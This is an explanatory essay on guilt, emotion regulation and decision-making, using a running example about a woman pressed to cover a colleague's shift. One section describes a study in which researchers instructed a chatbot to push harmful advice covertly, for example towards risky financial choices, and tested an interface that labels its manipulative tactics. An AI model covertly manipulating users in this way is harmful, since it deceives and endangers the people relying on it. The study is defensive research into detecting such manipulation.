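
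### Finding out where a feeling comes from

In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that the weather affected how satisfied people said they were with their lives. The effect disappeared when the researchers reminded people of the weather. They could then discount their mood as evidence about their lives, even if the mood hadn't changed. Lerner and colleagues describe a similar result for anger. Unrelated anger had less influence on the punishments people chose when they expected to justify their decisions to experts, although they felt just as angry as the others.

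Such corrections don't always work. In another experiment in the same review, disgust made participants get rid of their possessions even though researchers had warned them directly about this effect. Lerner and colleagues suspect that the successes are the exception, because people often lack the motivation to monitor how they decide, and find it difficult when they try. Skill at understanding emotions may help. When researchers told participants that their anxiety came from something unrelated, the anxiety had less effect on the risk estimates of those who had this skill.

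If Mara feels guilty because she snapped at her colleague on Tuesday, she can apologise for that and decide about the weekend separately. Her guilt about the little girl is different, because it is about the shift. Her colleague aroused it on purpose, but that doesn't show it is unfitting, and people who dismiss all guilt that others arouse will dismiss some that they deserve. Amy also set out to make Daniel feel guilty, and if he had dismissed her call as a guilt trip, he would have gone on ignoring the £2,000 he owed their grandmother.

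### Labelling a chatbot's tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation with a chatbot. In the study, 488 American adults rated how true a statement was on a 100-point scale, asked a chatbot for advice on the same topic over seven to ten messages, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the chatbot to push a harmful view without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

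The researchers randomly assigned 238 participants to use DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, these participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A tag marked every reply that used an emotional, cognitive or social tactic. Participants who clicked on a reply could see the relevant phrase, an explanation of how it might be influencing them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

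Participants with DISARM moved an average of 3.3 points towards the harmful view, compared with 15.3 points for those without it. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0.

This is a large effect, but the labels were unrealistically good. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took the label from that plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its users wouldn't provide that information. When the researchers tried to label replies from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Mara also has to judge from her colleague's words, without knowing the plan behind them.

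The experiment also lasted only one session, and it didn't test the tags, explanations and summary separately. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people using DISARM would still accept good advice from an honest one. After the researchers revealed the chatbot's aim, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had used DISARM, which may be a drawback of the tool.

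Participants could resist the chatbot without accusing it of anything. Of all the messages DISARM users sent, 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, while 28.4% argued with what it had said. Those who more often went along without objecting tended to move further towards its view, though people who are easier to persuade may object less. Mara could likewise ask whether the girl's father is free on Saturday without calling her colleague manipulative.

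### Reappraisal and suppression

The psychologist James Gross distinguishes two ways of dealing with an emotion. Reappraisal means reinterpreting a situation to change its emotional effect. Suppression means hiding the signs of an emotion that has already started. *Cognitive reappraisal and expressive suppression strategies role in the emotion regulation* explains that reappraisal acts before the emotional response has fully developed, so it can change the whole response.

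According to research that Lerner and colleagues review, suppression changes what people show but has little or no effect on what they feel. It also takes mental effort and makes people remember less about what set off the emotion. If Mara just keeps a straight face, her guilt may push her towards the shift as strongly as before, and she may not take in that her colleague has known the date since January. *The influence of emotion regulation on convergent thinking under different cognitive loads* found that suppression did reduce negative feelings, but reappraisal reduced them more, even when participants had a lot to keep in mind.

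Reappraisal may also affect decisions. In an experiment by Eran Halperin and colleagues, Israelis randomly assigned to reappraisal training supported conciliatory policies towards Palestinians more than a control group did, both one week and five months later. Lerner and colleagues found few other studies of this kind, so it is unclear how far the result applies to private decisions.

In the earlier model of guilt, Mara took the shift because she thought refusing would let her colleague down by 80 points. Suppose she then remembers that the girl has a competition every month and her father usually goes. If this lowers her estimate to 50 points, then with a sensitivity of 0.5 she expects 25 points of guilt. That is less than the 30 points she would lose by taking the shift, so she refuses.

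Reinterpreting a situation is risky because a false interpretation can be as comforting as a true one. Ben, who left his friend waiting in the cold outside the hospital, could tell himself that she needed the fresh air. Someone whose partner keeps threatening to leave could decide that the threats are a sign of love. A sensible test is whether one could mention the facts behind the new interpretation to the other person without embarrassment.

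Reappraisal is also hardest during a strong emotion, when people most need it. *Which emotion regulation strategy is efficient for whom?* notes that people are less likely to try it then because it is difficult to reinterpret the situation. It may be better to leave the room before trying.

### Waiting before answering

In one experiment that Lerner and colleagues describe, anger changed people's decisions immediately but not after a ten-minute delay. They add that this may be rare, since people can hold a grudge for years. Waiting is also difficult because many emotions prepare us to act at once.

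Some laws give people time to reconsider after they have agreed to buy something. Since the early 1970s, Americans have had three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. At hearings held before the rule was adopted, one witness said that salesmen could make people feel so guilty about refusing that they bought things they knew they couldn't afford. The rule was meant to let these buyers change their minds once the salesman had gone.

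Few buyers seem to use cooling-off periods to cancel a purchase. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that had to offer one. Of those that gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also told buyers about the right to cancel. Sovern told Marketplace, in *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), that there was still little evidence of frequent use.

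One explanation is that most buyers are happy with their purchases. But Sovern cites 68 complaints that a consumer council received about door-to-door sales in Michigan, which already had a cooling-off law. Only seven of the buyers had asked the seller to cancel within three business days, so even unhappy buyers often didn't use the right in time. The law could still help if it made sellers less pushy, though Sovern thinks cancellations are probably too rare for that.

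Another problem is that the buyer has to act to cancel the sale. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports Australian research in which people kept their first choice even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. A law could therefore cancel the sale unless the buyer confirmed it a few days later.

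Mara can do this for herself by waiting before she says yes. If she says she will answer tomorrow, she has time to remember the swap while she can still offer it, and to ask a friend what they think, since even one ally makes a group easier to resist.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Her colleague has less time to find somebody else, and a delay can weaken a good motive as well as a bad one. Ben should apologise to his friend today, while he still feels guilty enough to do it properly.

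### Questions Mara could ask

Before answering a request that makes her feel bad about refusing, Mara could ask herself:

1. Do I have to answer now?
2. What am I feeling, and is it about this request or something else?
3. What have I done or promised that would make the feeling fitting?
4. What could I do besides saying yes or no?
5. Would I still say yes if this person couldn't punish me for refusing?

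In the swimming competition example, she has made no promise, and she could answer tomorrow and offer a swap. If she wants to agree only to avoid a month of silence, she should also consider that giving in may invite more requests later.

Suppose the same colleague rings one evening in tears. Her daughter is in hospital with appendicitis, and her night shift starts in an hour. Mara is irritated at first and wonders whether this is another performance.

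Mara does have to answer now, so her rule about waiting doesn't help. Her irritation is about the weekends, not about tonight. She also feels sorry for her colleague. That is fitting if the girl is ill, and Mara can hear a nurse asking about the girl's allergies. Mara hasn't promised anything, but people can have good reason to help without owing it. She asks whether the manager has found anyone else, and the manager hasn't. She is rested, has no plans, and would want to help even if her colleague could never hold a refusal against her, so she says yes.
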